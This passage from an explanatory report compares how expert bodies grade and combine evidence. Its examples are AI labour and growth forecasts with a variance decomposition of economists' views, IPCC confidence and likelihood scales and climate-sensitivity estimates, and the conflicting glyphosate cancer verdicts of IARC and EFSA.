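On this evidence, a panel could say that young workers in exposed occupations have lost ground in both countries, and that nobody has established how much of the loss AI caused. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a similar position in its list of evidence gaps, writing that current research allows no clear conclusion about labour-market effects. The American researchers' view is also similar. Chandar (2025) wrote of "enormous uncertainty" in *AI and Labor Markets*, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described the study only as "consistent with" the idea that AI is hurting entry-level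 workers.

Someone who read only the passage on institutions would form a firmer impression and might base policy on it. A minister, for example, might conclude that Danish-style labour laws protect young people from AI.

The panel usefully warns that most of this evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal employment, so policy based on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Adding data from a third rich country would not remove this limitation.

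### Forecasts for the whole economy

The macroeconomic forecasts that the panel says "span an order of magnitude" measure different things. The lowest predicts that AI will add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. A middle group predicts that gross domestic product will be 5% to 7% higher after the same period. The highest is a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. That is a 900% increase in output, so the list covers far more than one order of magnitude.

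Some of the estimates that Karger and colleagues review are easier to compare, because they all concern how much AI adds to annual growth in total factor productivity. Daron Acemoglu puts it at about 0.07 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel at between 0.5 and 1.3. The highest figure is about 19 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks firms can automate profitably. Acemoglu thinks most tasks now exposed to AI are either of low value or ones AI can't yet do reliably.

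To anchor this range, the panel cited a survey by Karger and colleagues and reported that the median expert expects AI to add roughly 1.2% a year to total factor productivity (TFP) by 2030. But 1.2% is the economists' median forecast for TFP growth from all causes, which was already 0.97% in 2025. Karger and colleagues describe the implied acceleration from AI as about half of the 0.65 percentage points that the computer boom arguably added in the late 1990s. The panel therefore overstated AI's contribution by a factor of roughly four or five.

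### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

The survey itself is more informative than the panel's use of it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues obtained forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Participants gave odds for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

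- Slow: AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecast for annual US economic growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.5% overall, 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. They expected unemployment among workers aged 20 to 24 to be 9.5% in 2030, or 11% with rapid progress. Both figures are within the historical range.

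Experts' forecasts can vary because the experts expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress but disagree about what it will do to the economy. Each expert may also be unsure. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that experts disagreed mainly about AI progress. To measure how much each reason matters, Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition, which splits the total spread of the forecasts into parts that add up to 100%.

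They asked the economists for a low, middle and high forecast of growth, both overall and for the rapid scenario, and fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers. From these they worked out what each economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate, treating those two scenarios as one. They then pooled everything. A draw from the pool means picking a scenario, picking an economist, and taking a growth rate from that economist's distribution for that scenario. If Y is growth, S the scenario, F the forecaster and E an average, the variance of the pool is:

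Var(Y) = E(Var(Y | S, F)) + E(Var(E(Y | S, F) | S)) + E(Var(E(Y | S) | F)) + Var(E(E(Y | S) | F))

The vertical bar means "given". For the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, the four terms came out as follows, in the same order:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
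| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% |

With only two scenarios, the last term equals D² × Var(p), where p is the chance each economist gives to rapid progress and D is the difference in average growth between the scenarios. This term is tiny here because D is about one percentage point, judging by the published shares.

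An invented example in the paper shows that the method can give the opposite answer. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Expected growth now differs by more than five points between the two scenarios, and 89% of the variance comes from not knowing which one will happen. A and B disagree mostly about the odds of rapid progress.

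In a footnote, the panel summarises the real result by saying that the vast majority of expert disagreement lies within scenarios, so "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances". The panel is right about where the disagreement lies. Disagreement makes up 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that concerns growth within a scenario. But the panel leaves out the largest finding, that the other 83.6% of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty.

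The panel also attaches the footnote to its TFP figure, but the decomposition does not cover TFP. Karger and colleagues asked only for a middle forecast of TFP, so there were no individual ranges to decompose. The growth forecasts also have little to do with how labour markets absorb AI, for which the survey has separate results.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different AI, in which case some disagreement about technology would look like disagreement about economics. They also acknowledge that they had to drop 11% to 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because those distributions were incoherent.

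Merging the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 16.8% to 60%, and the decomposition counts the effects of this large disagreement about AI as disagreement within a scenario. But median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation suggests that about 2% of the total variance is misclassified this way, which is too little to support Cunningham's view.

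Other evidence supports this. A separate expert panel gave rapid progress higher odds in February 2026, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, while the median economist expects 6% in 2030 even with rapid progress. Different expectations of AI can't fully explain that gap, although the most extreme views in the industry may go beyond what the rapid scenario describes.

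A panel should respond differently to forecasters' uncertainty than to their disagreement. If debate led all the economists to adopt the same central forecasts and odds, but each remained as unsure as before, the standard deviation of their 2030 growth forecasts would fall only from 1.49 to about 1.37 percentage points. Better data on how firms use AI would probably reduce the spread more than debate would.

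In forecasts of the share of American adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement between forecasters accounts for about 40% of the variance among economists and 62% among AI professionals. If the AI professionals settled their differences, the standard deviation of their combined forecast would fall from 6.9 to about 4.2 percentage points, so a panel would have good reason to bring them together and ask why they differ.

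## How the IPCC states confidence and combines evidence on climate change

Since 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has given its authors written guidance on how to grade their findings. The UN's AI panel, which the IPCC partly inspired, does not yet grade its findings.

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments and various observer organisations nominate scientists, several hundred of whom review the published literature in cycles of about seven years. They cited some 60,000 works in the sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023. Bommasani (2025), who would like AI researchers to copy parts of the process, says in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the authors reach agreement by discussion, not by vote. When discussion fails, IPCC authors have a standard vocabulary for telling readers that they disagree.

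### The two scales

That vocabulary comes from the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). It has one scale for confidence, which rates how well a finding is supported, and another for likelihood, which gives the probability of an outcome.

IPCC authors base their level of confidence on two ratings. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence, but no formula converts the ratings into a level, so two teams could choose different levels for the same ratings. If the evidence is limited and the agreement is low, authors publish those two ratings without a confidence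 level.

Unlike GRADE, which gives a single rating, the IPCC labels evidence and agreement separately, so a reader can distinguish a few studies that agree from many that don't. This distinction is lost when chapter authors combine the two labels into "medium confidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore require the chapter to include a "traceable account" of how its authors judged the evidence.

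The likelihood scale has numbers:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least about two in three, and possibly far higher.

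Confidence is not a probability, and "high confidence" does not stand for 80% or any other figure. Nor may authors write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. How much they may claim depends on how much they know about the quantity in question:

| What the authors know | What they publish |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood | Labels for evidence and agreement only |
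| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and the assumptions |
| A range | The probability of the range, if possible; otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or percentiles from it |

The last two rows require high or very high confidence, so if "very likely" appears in an IPCC report without a stated confidence level, readers can assume the IPCC considers the evidence behind it good.

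The seventh assessment, now in progress, appears to be using the same rules. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee wrote for two workshops in February and which the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The rules may change, because one aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. Any change would come late for the volume on physical science, whose first draft went to expert reviewers in August (IPCC, 2026).

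Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, objects that the IPCC kept the framework unchanged despite criticism that fifth-assessment authors had applied it inconsistently, and that the differences between its scales remained unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* raises a related objection, that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment rather than a process others could repeat, though neither Mastrandrea and colleagues nor GRADE's designers promised repeatability.

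### Forty years at 1.5 to 4.5°C

Climate sensitivity is the warming that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually cause. In 1979 Jule Charney and colleagues, writing for the US National Research Council, estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. They did not say how likely the true value was to fall within that range. In 2013 the IPCC published the same range.

The 2013 range was more informative than the old one because the IPCC called it "likely", meaning there was up to a one in three chance that the true value was below 1.5°C or above 4.5°C. Still, 34 years of research had not moved either end. Halving the uncertainty would be worth $10 trillion, according to one estimate that assumes governments would respond optimally to the new information.

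This history comes from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), which attributes the lack of progress partly to the nature of the evidence. The evidence comes from several disciplines, no strand is conclusive, and few scientists fully understand more than one or two. Earlier reviewers had noticed that the strands roughly agreed, but had not worked out what they implied jointly. The 25 researchers set out to do that under the World Climate Research Programme, not the IPCC.

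Researchers had defined climate sensitivity in several ways, some of them vague, which caused part of the apparent conflict between estimates. Sherwood and colleagues began by defining it as the long-term warming per doubling of carbon dioxide that one would infer from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling. In climate models, the full warming after thousands of years is about 6% higher on average.

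Next they needed an equation that applied to all the evidence:

S = −F / λ

S is the sensitivity. F is the extra energy that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, about 4.0 watts per square metre. λ (lambda) is the change in the planet's energy balance for each degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer planet sheds more energy to space.

Sherwood and colleagues estimated λ at −1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44, from the physics of clouds, water vapour, ice and so on. Dividing 4.0 by 1.30 gives a sensitivity of about 3.1°C. The sensitivity is 2.3°C if λ is one standard deviation stronger, at −1.74, and 4.7°C if it is one standard deviation weaker, at −0.86. An error in λ therefore changes the sensitivity more when λ is weaker than estimated, which is one reason high values are so hard to exclude.

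### Multiplying the evidence

Sherwood and colleagues used three lines of evidence.

- Processes: present-day observations and detailed models of how clouds, ice and water vapour respond to warming.
- History: how much the world has warmed in the industrial era, and what drove the warming.
- Past climates: chiefly the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, when the world was 3 to 7°C colder than in recent preindustrial times, and a period some 3 million years ago when it was 1 to 5°C warmer.

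For the historical record and past climates, they estimated how probable the evidence would be at each possible climate sensitivity. Statisticians call this probability a likelihood, but the IPCC uses that word for the probability of an outcome.

On a scale where the best-fitting value scores 1, a climate sensitivity of 6°C scores about 0.35 against the evidence from cold periods. For 6°C to be right, ice age temperatures would have to be at the coldest end of the estimates, and the ice sheets would have to have had less than half the effect on the energy balance that most studies find. Against the evidence from the warm period, 6°C scores about 0.4. Neither score is low enough to dismiss 6°C, but if the two kinds of evidence are independent, the scores multiply to 0.14, and 6°C begins to look doubtful.

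The full calculation does this for every value of λ, and for all three lines:

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | processes) × p(history | λ) × p(past climates | λ)

Here p means probability and ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula approximates the one they used, and they consider the approximation very good.

Lines of evidence that give very different ranges need not conflict. Sherwood and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one line of evidence shows that S is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0 and 4°C. Together, they show that S is between 3 and 4°C.

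Multiplying the likelihoods from the separate lines of evidence gave a median climate sensitivity of 3.1°C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The lower end of the 66% range is more than a degree above the long-standing lower bound of 1.5°C.

### Why independence matters

A small example shows how much depends on the lines being independent. Suppose two studies put the sensitivity at 3°C and 4°C, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are independent, the curves multiply like this:

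exp(−(x − 3)²/2) × exp(−(x − 4)²/2) ∝ exp(−(x − 3.5)²)

The result is a normal curve centred on 3.5°C, with a variance of 0.5 (a standard deviation of 0.71) and a 95% range of 2.1 to 4.9°C.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both teams relied on the same climate model. The best combined estimate is still 3.5, but its variance is

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.75

The standard deviation is now 0.87, and the 95% range runs from 1.8 to 5.2°C. A panel that wrongly assumed the studies were independent would publish a range 18% too narrow. Adding more studies of the same kind would not help much, because with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the variance would never fall below 0.5, however many studies there were. Two independent studies are enough to reach a variance of 0.5.

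Multiplying the two curves is also quite different from averaging them, which is essentially how Karger and colleagues pooled economists' forecasts of growth. Averaging gives a standard deviation of 1.12, wider than either study's. Multiplying makes sense if the studies provide separate evidence about the same quantity. If two experts draw different conclusions from the same evidence, multiplying their curves would count that evidence twice, and averaging is safer. A panel therefore has to work out whether the evidence is separate before it chooses a method.

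### Looking for shared errors

Sherwood and colleagues therefore looked for errors that could affect several lines of evidence at once. Climate models were the obvious place to look, because scientists use them to help interpret all three lines. Modellers also know how much the world has warmed, and may have discarded models that didn't match it. If so, the process evidence would partly repeat the historical evidence. To guard against this, the team checked the main feedbacks against observations and against models that nobody uses to simulate the climate.

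Some shared errors do little harm because they push two lines of evidence in opposite directions. For instance, if dust and other airborne particles cool the planet less than scientists think, the historical evidence makes climate sensitivity look too low and the ice-age evidence makes it look too high. The team ignored errors of this kind, so the final range is, if anything, too wide.

The process evidence and the historical evidence may share one error. The tropical oceans have warmed in a pattern that climate models do not fully reproduce. If carbon dioxide caused that pattern, rather than a temporary fluctuation, both lines of evidence overstate climate sensitivity. Using those two lines alone, the 90% range is 2.2 to 6.9°C if they are independent and 2.1 to 7.4°C if they share this error. The difference is small because the shared part of the error is small, with a correlation of about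 0.2 by the published figures.

Nobody can test for a shared error that nobody has thought of, so the team removed whole lines of evidence to see how the result changed. They also varied the prior, the probabilities assigned before looking at the evidence. The baseline prior treats all values of each feedback as equally probable, while the alternative does the same for all values of S up to 20°C, which favours high sensitivities.

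| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Alternative prior | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| No historical evidence | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| No evidence from cold periods | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| No process evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| No evidence from past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| No process evidence, alternative prior | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

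Sherwood and colleagues concluded that the 66% range stays within 2.3 to 4.5°C under the tests they considered plausible. This raises the lower end of the old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but leaves the upper end where Charney put it.

That upper end depends on which tests one accepts. The last two rows of the table exceed 4.5°C, but the team did not use them to set the bounds. They argue that dropping the process evidence would mean dismissing much of what physicists know about the climate. That seems right, but it is a judgment, and a reader who distrusted it would be left with a higher upper end.

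The team was stricter about adding evidence. They analysed a burst of warming about 56 million years ago, which supports their conclusions, and published the analysis but left it out of their combined estimate. Researchers reconstruct that warming with much the same methods as the warm period 3 million years ago, so the two reconstructions probably share errors.

According to *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity*, the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity in its latest assessment by combining lines of evidence in a way it had not done before. Sensitivities varied more across the newest generation of climate models than across the previous one, and the highest were higher. If the IPCC had used the spread of the models as its range, it would have reported that uncertainty was growing.

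### Outcomes that nobody can rule out

A range that covers two-thirds or even nine-tenths of the probability omits the outcomes that worry people most. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors to describe these unlikely outcomes as well, in numbers if possible and in words if not, because they can matter a great deal if they are large or irreversible. Authors should normally leave out findings of low or very low confidence, but may include them for "areas of major concern" if they explain why.

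The best-known case is rapid loss of Antarctic ice, which could add greatly to sea-level rise, though scientists disagree about how fast the ice could go. In 2007 the IPCC left rapid changes in ice flow out of its headline range for sea-level rise. The omission was defensible because the IPCC had no agreed way to estimate their effect. But anyone who saw the range without the accompanying text, such as an engineer planning a sea wall, could easily have mistaken the top of the range for the worst case.

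In 2021 the IPCC again gave a headline range for sea-level rise, but it also presented much faster ice loss as a separate case, which it labelled low confidence. This is better than giving the range alone, because the disputed figure doesn't distort the main estimate, and engineers still learn that a larger rise is possible and can decide whether to plan for it.

"Low confidence" means that the evidence is thin or that experts disagree about it, but readers can mistake it for a claim that the outcome is improbable. Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest rating a cause and its effect separately, which would help here. Authors might have little confidence that an ice sheet will collapse, but great confidence that the sea would rise by several metres if it did. A single rating for the whole chain would hide their confidence in the effect.

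### Words that readers misread

The likelihood scale works only if readers know it. Experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues suggest that many do not, and tend to read its terms as less extreme than the IPCC intends. A reader who thinks "very likely" means 70% will believe the finding has a 30% chance of being wrong, when the IPCC means at most 10%. Mastrandrea and colleagues were also aware that people may read the same word differently when the consequences seem graver. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* expresses doubt that the IPCC's careful wording always makes matters clearer.

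The usual response is to print the numbers next to the likelihood terms. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a probability range, such as 90–95%, instead of a term. They also suggest stating both the chance of an outcome and the chance of avoiding it, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. None of this helps with confidence levels, because the IPCC doesn't assign numbers to them.

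### Whether consensus makes the findings too cautious

Some critics think the IPCC understates the danger. They argue that when a large group has to agree on a sentence, the easiest way to handle an alarming but disputed result is to soften it or leave it out, and that scientists generally fear raising a false alarm more than missing a real danger. The IPCC's treatment of Antarctic ice in 2007 fits this account. Its treatment of climate sensitivity partly fits too, because it kept including values near 1.5°C that Sherwood and colleagues later found hard to reconcile with any line of evidence. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, an article on the Swiss financial site cash.ch, reports that many of the IPCC's predictions have come true faster than expected.

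These examples are suggestive, but critics chose them with hindsight. Only a count of all the IPCC's forecasts, including those that proved too high, could show whether it tends to be too cautious. The 1.5 to 4.5°C range may have persisted because IPCC authors saw no good reason to change it, or because they anchored on a familiar figure, which would bias them towards past estimates but not necessarily towards caution.

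Mastrandrea and colleagues were more worried that groups become overconfident. People who discuss a question together tend to converge on one view and then publish too narrow a range around it. Their remedy is for each author to write down an estimate before the discussion begins, so that the group can see how far apart its members were. They also remind authors that wording a finding to avoid false alarms means stressing different information than wording it to avoid missed warnings, but they do not tell authors which to prefer.

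### Governments and the summary

Most ministers read an IPCC volume's Summary for Policymakers rather than its full 2,000 to 3,000 pages. Scientists draft the summary and governments approve it line by line, which gives governments far more control over it than they have over the International AI Safety Report.

Before the approval, outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. For one volume of the sixth assessment, the two rounds produced about 54,000 comments. The authors must answer every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and answers. Governments then review the summary again and negotiate its wording at a plenary meeting, where they almost always reach consensus.

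A government could water down a finding it dislikes in the summary, but it cannot negotiate the sentences of the underlying chapters, because governments can only accept or reject the full report. Readers can therefore check the summary against the chapters. This check is imperfect because authors may make small changes to the chapters afterwards to match the approved summary, a step known as "trickle-back".

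In return, the IPCC gets a summary that governments find hard to disown. Once it is approved, all governments recognise the findings as a factual basis, according to cash.ch. Governments take part so that they feel ownership of the document and are more likely to act on it, according to Science|Business' *Playing semantics risks undermining climate action*. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) credits IPCC findings with contributing to the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement. Countries seem unlikely to make such a commitment based on a report they could dismiss as someone else's opinion.

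Delay has recently been a bigger problem than wording. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three main volumes of the seventh assessment by 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want longer. They argue that haste would harm the science and exclude researchers from countries with fewer resources, who do the work unpaid alongside their jobs. Some of these countries sell a lot of oil, gas or coal, but the argument about resources has merit, and Kenya's representative has made it too.

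Governments failed to agree on the IPCC's report timetable in Addis Ababa in October 2026. On 4 December they approved a 2027 budget, which allows the work to continue, but put off deciding the publication dates until their next in-person meeting, in Singapore in March, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

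## Why cancer agencies and regulators disagreed about glyphosate

Between March 2015 and September 2016, four official bodies published conclusions on whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, causes cancer. The first seemed to contradict the other three. Governments that wanted advice had no single text that they had all accepted, like the one the IPCC gives its member governments.

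| Body | Date | What it had to judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO) | March 2015 | Whether glyphosate can cause cancer | "Probably carcinogenic to humans" |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | November 2015 | Whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard and how much is safe, before the EU decided whether to renew its approval | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" |
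| Joint meeting on pesticide residues of WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization | May 2016 | Whether residues in food endanger consumers | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk through the diet |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | September 2016 | Whether glyphosate causes cancer at the doses people encounter | "Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at those doses |

Monsanto launched glyphosate in 1974 as the active ingredient of Roundup, and Bayer bought the company in 2018. A lot of money and thousands of lawsuits by people with cancer depended on what the cancer agencies and regulators concluded.

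### Hazard and risk

In a hazard assessment, scientists judge whether a substance can cause cancer at all. In a risk assessment, they estimate how likely it is to do so at people's actual levels of exposure. IARC assesses only hazard. Its categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. In October 2015, IARC put red meat in the same category as glyphosate.

This distinction alone reconciles IARC with the joint meeting. A chemical might cause cancer in people who spray it for decades and still be harmless in the traces found in bread. The joint meeting could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, but it considered this irrelevant to people's diets. David Eastmond, a toxicologist who took part, called the overall picture "messy" in FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026).

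The EPA explains its disagreement with IARC the same way. Its web page *Glyphosate*, last updated in August 2026, says that IARC considers whether a chemical can cause cancer under any conditions, while the EPA considers expected real-world exposures. That is only partly right. In the EPA's guidelines, "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is one of five labels for the evidence that a chemical causes cancer, so the label is largely a judgment about hazard, even with a proviso about doses.

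The explanation fails for the European authority, EFSA, which had to judge the hazard because EU law bars nearly all use of pesticides that officials classify as known or presumed human carcinogens, whatever the exposure. *Glyphosate*, EFSA's announcement of its verdict, used the word "hazard". EFSA and IARC therefore disagreed about the hazard itself.

### How IARC arrived at "probably"

IARC brought 17 experts from 11 countries to Lyon for eight days to assess glyphosate and four other pesticides (IARC 2015). They screened about 1,000 publications and other sources for glyphosate. Under IARC's procedure, experts rate each kind of evidence separately, then combine the ratings according to set rules (IARC 2018, a conference poster).

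- Studies of people: "limited". The experts found a credible link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, but could not rule out chance, bias or some other cause.
- Studies of animals: "sufficient". This rating normally requires a causal link in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. The experts relied chiefly on two studies of male mice, one with rare kidney tumours and the other with tumours of the blood vessels.
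- Studies of mechanisms: "strong". The experts concluded that glyphosate can damage DNA and causes oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that harms cells.

The usual combinations are:

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
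| Inadequate | Sufficient | 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | 3, not classifiable |

Kathryn Guyton, an IARC toxicologist, explained in Scientific American's *Widely Used Herbicide Linked to Cancer* that limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence put glyphosate in category 2A. Strong evidence about mechanisms can move a substance to a higher or lower category, but in this case it supported the classification without changing it.

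The rule makes the verdict easier to trace than the IPCC's confidence levels, but also sensitive to a single rating. If the experts had rated the animal evidence "limited", glyphosate would have been classified as only "possibly" carcinogenic. "Probably" doesn't stand for any numerical probability, so it resembles the IPCC's "medium confidence" more than its "likely".

EFSA's view of the human evidence was fairly close to IARC's. It called the evidence of a link with lymphoma "very limited". The two agencies disagreed more about the animal studies.

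### Which studies counted

Regulators require pesticide companies to pay for long-term tests on rats and mice. Companies have traditionally kept the full reports confidential, although regulators can read them. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, so that other scientists can check it.

Some company studies of glyphosate met IARC's condition because the EPA or the joint meeting had published the details. Seven others, three on mice and four on rats, had appeared only as summaries in a 2015 review article, with tumour counts in an online supplement. IARC's *Some Organophosphate Insecticides and Herbicides* (2017), the full account of the evaluation, describes all seven. The experts decided they couldn't evaluate these studies because the summaries lacked information such as the statistical methods, the animals' survival and how pathologists had examined the tissue.

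The omitted studies had mixed results, so their omission does not clearly explain IARC's verdict. None of the four rat studies reported a significant increase in tumours, but two of the three mouse studies did. Both found more lymphomas, the type of cancer IARC was concerned about in people.

Each policy has drawbacks. Company studies generally follow standard protocols, with about 50 animals of each sex at each dose, and regulators can ask for the records of individual animals. Academic studies can be much weaker. IARC's experts rejected a published study of a glyphosate product partly because it had only ten rats of each sex per group. But when a company study is confidential, outsiders have to trust the regulator's reading of a report from a company that wants a particular result. AI developers' confidential safety tests have the same problem.

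The choice of sources mattered most on the question of whether glyphosate damages DNA. In 2019, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has been an expert witness for people suing Monsanto, compared the evidence that the EPA and IARC used. By his count, 99% of the company-commissioned tests that the EPA relied on were negative, while about 70% of the published tests that IARC relied on were positive. Companies may have designed tests that were unlikely to find harm, or academics may have left negative results unpublished. The two sets of tests also differed in what they tested.

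Many of the published tests used commercial weedkillers, which contain ingredients besides glyphosate. Some include polyethoxylated tallow amine, a soap-like substance that helps glyphosate enter the plant and can itself be toxic. EFSA assessed pure glyphosate and left the products to the national authorities that license them. IARC considered both. Farmers use the products, so studies of farmers cannot separate the effect of glyphosate from that of the other ingredients. IARC argued that it was implausible to blame only the additives, because pure glyphosate had caused tumours in animals and damaged DNA. This argument is less convincing to anyone who doubts the mouse results.

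### Two ways to compare tumour rates

In one of the mouse studies that IARC could not evaluate, the result depended heavily on the choice of statistical test. Each group had 51 male mice.

| Glyphosate in feed (parts per million) | Mice with malignant lymphoma |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 5 |

A pairwise comparison tests one dosed group against the untreated group. For five cases against none, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

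A trend test uses all four groups and checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. The standard version, the Cochran-Armitage test, calculates

z = Σ xᵢ(dᵢ − d̄) / √[p(1 − p) Σ nᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)²]

where xᵢ is the number of mice with tumours in a group, nᵢ the number of mice, dᵢ the dose, d̄ the average dose and p the overall tumour rate. Here z is 14,500 / 5,413, or about 2.7, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.007. The same 204 mice therefore provide either no significant evidence or fairly strong evidence.

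IARC's experts gave weight to trends in tumour rates. EFSA considered the trends too, but gave more weight to the lack of significant pairwise results. It also cited the fact that tumours increased only at very high doses, that results differed between studies, and that the rates were within the range seen in untreated mice in other experiments.

The trend test is better if a chemical's effect grows with the dose, because it includes the middle dose groups. Pairwise tests can also produce odd positive results. In one rat study, benign pancreatic tumours occurred in 1 of 58 untreated males and in 8 of 57 at the lowest dose. The difference was significant, but IARC's experts noted that there was no trend of the rate rising with the dose.

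EFSA still had reason to worry that some positive results were due to chance. Pathologists examine many organs in both sexes, and an assessor who runs 200 independent tests at the 5% level should expect about ten positives even if the chemical is harmless. The best response is to check whether the same tumour recurs in other studies, which is harder for a body that can't read all of them.

### The open letter

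In November 2015 Christopher Portier, a former US government scientist, and 95 others wrote an open letter to the EU's health commissioner asking the EU to disregard EFSA's conclusion. Portier had advised IARC's meeting on glyphosate and later worked as a paid expert for lawyers suing Monsanto.

The signatories argued that, under international guidance, a significant result in either a trend test or a pairwise test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. They also said assessors should compare dosed animals mainly with untreated animals in the same experiment, because tumor rates in other experiments vary with the laboratory and the decade. They accused EFSA of playing down the human evidence and objected that outsiders could not check its unpublished sources.

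EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, replied in January 2016 that the agency had judged all the evidence, including studies that IARC had not used. He also pointed out that EFSA had assessed the pure substance, while IARC had looked at products as well. On this view, a significant trend did not settle the matter by itself, and assessors had to weigh it against the other findings.

The exchange identified the central question fairly clearly, which was how assessors should treat a significant trend in one study when other studies don't repeat it. But neither side proposed a way to settle it, such as having both groups reanalyse the same raw data under rules agreed in advance. The signatories were not a random sample of experts, so their number is weak evidence of how scientists in general would have judged the mouse data.

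### What studies of farmers found

Most of the studies linking glyphosate to lymphoma were case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with and without the disease about their past pesticide use. People who are ill may search their memories harder, which can create a false link. IARC's experts pooled the studies available in 2015 and found a relative risk of 1.3 for people who had used glyphosate (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65).

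Chang and Delzell's 2016 *Systematic review and meta-analysis of glyphosate exposure and risk of lymphohematopoietic cancers*, funded by Monsanto, also produced an estimate of 1.3. They concluded that the studies had not established a causal link. IARC's finding of "limited" evidence allows for the same doubts, so the main disagreement was over what to do with a weak association that might be real.

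The Agricultural Health Study avoids relying on what people remember after a diagnosis by recording their pesticide use first and then tracking who falls ill. It covers more than 50,000 farmers and other pesticide users in two US states. In 2015 IARC discounted its finding of no link because the follow-up had been too short for many cancers to appear.

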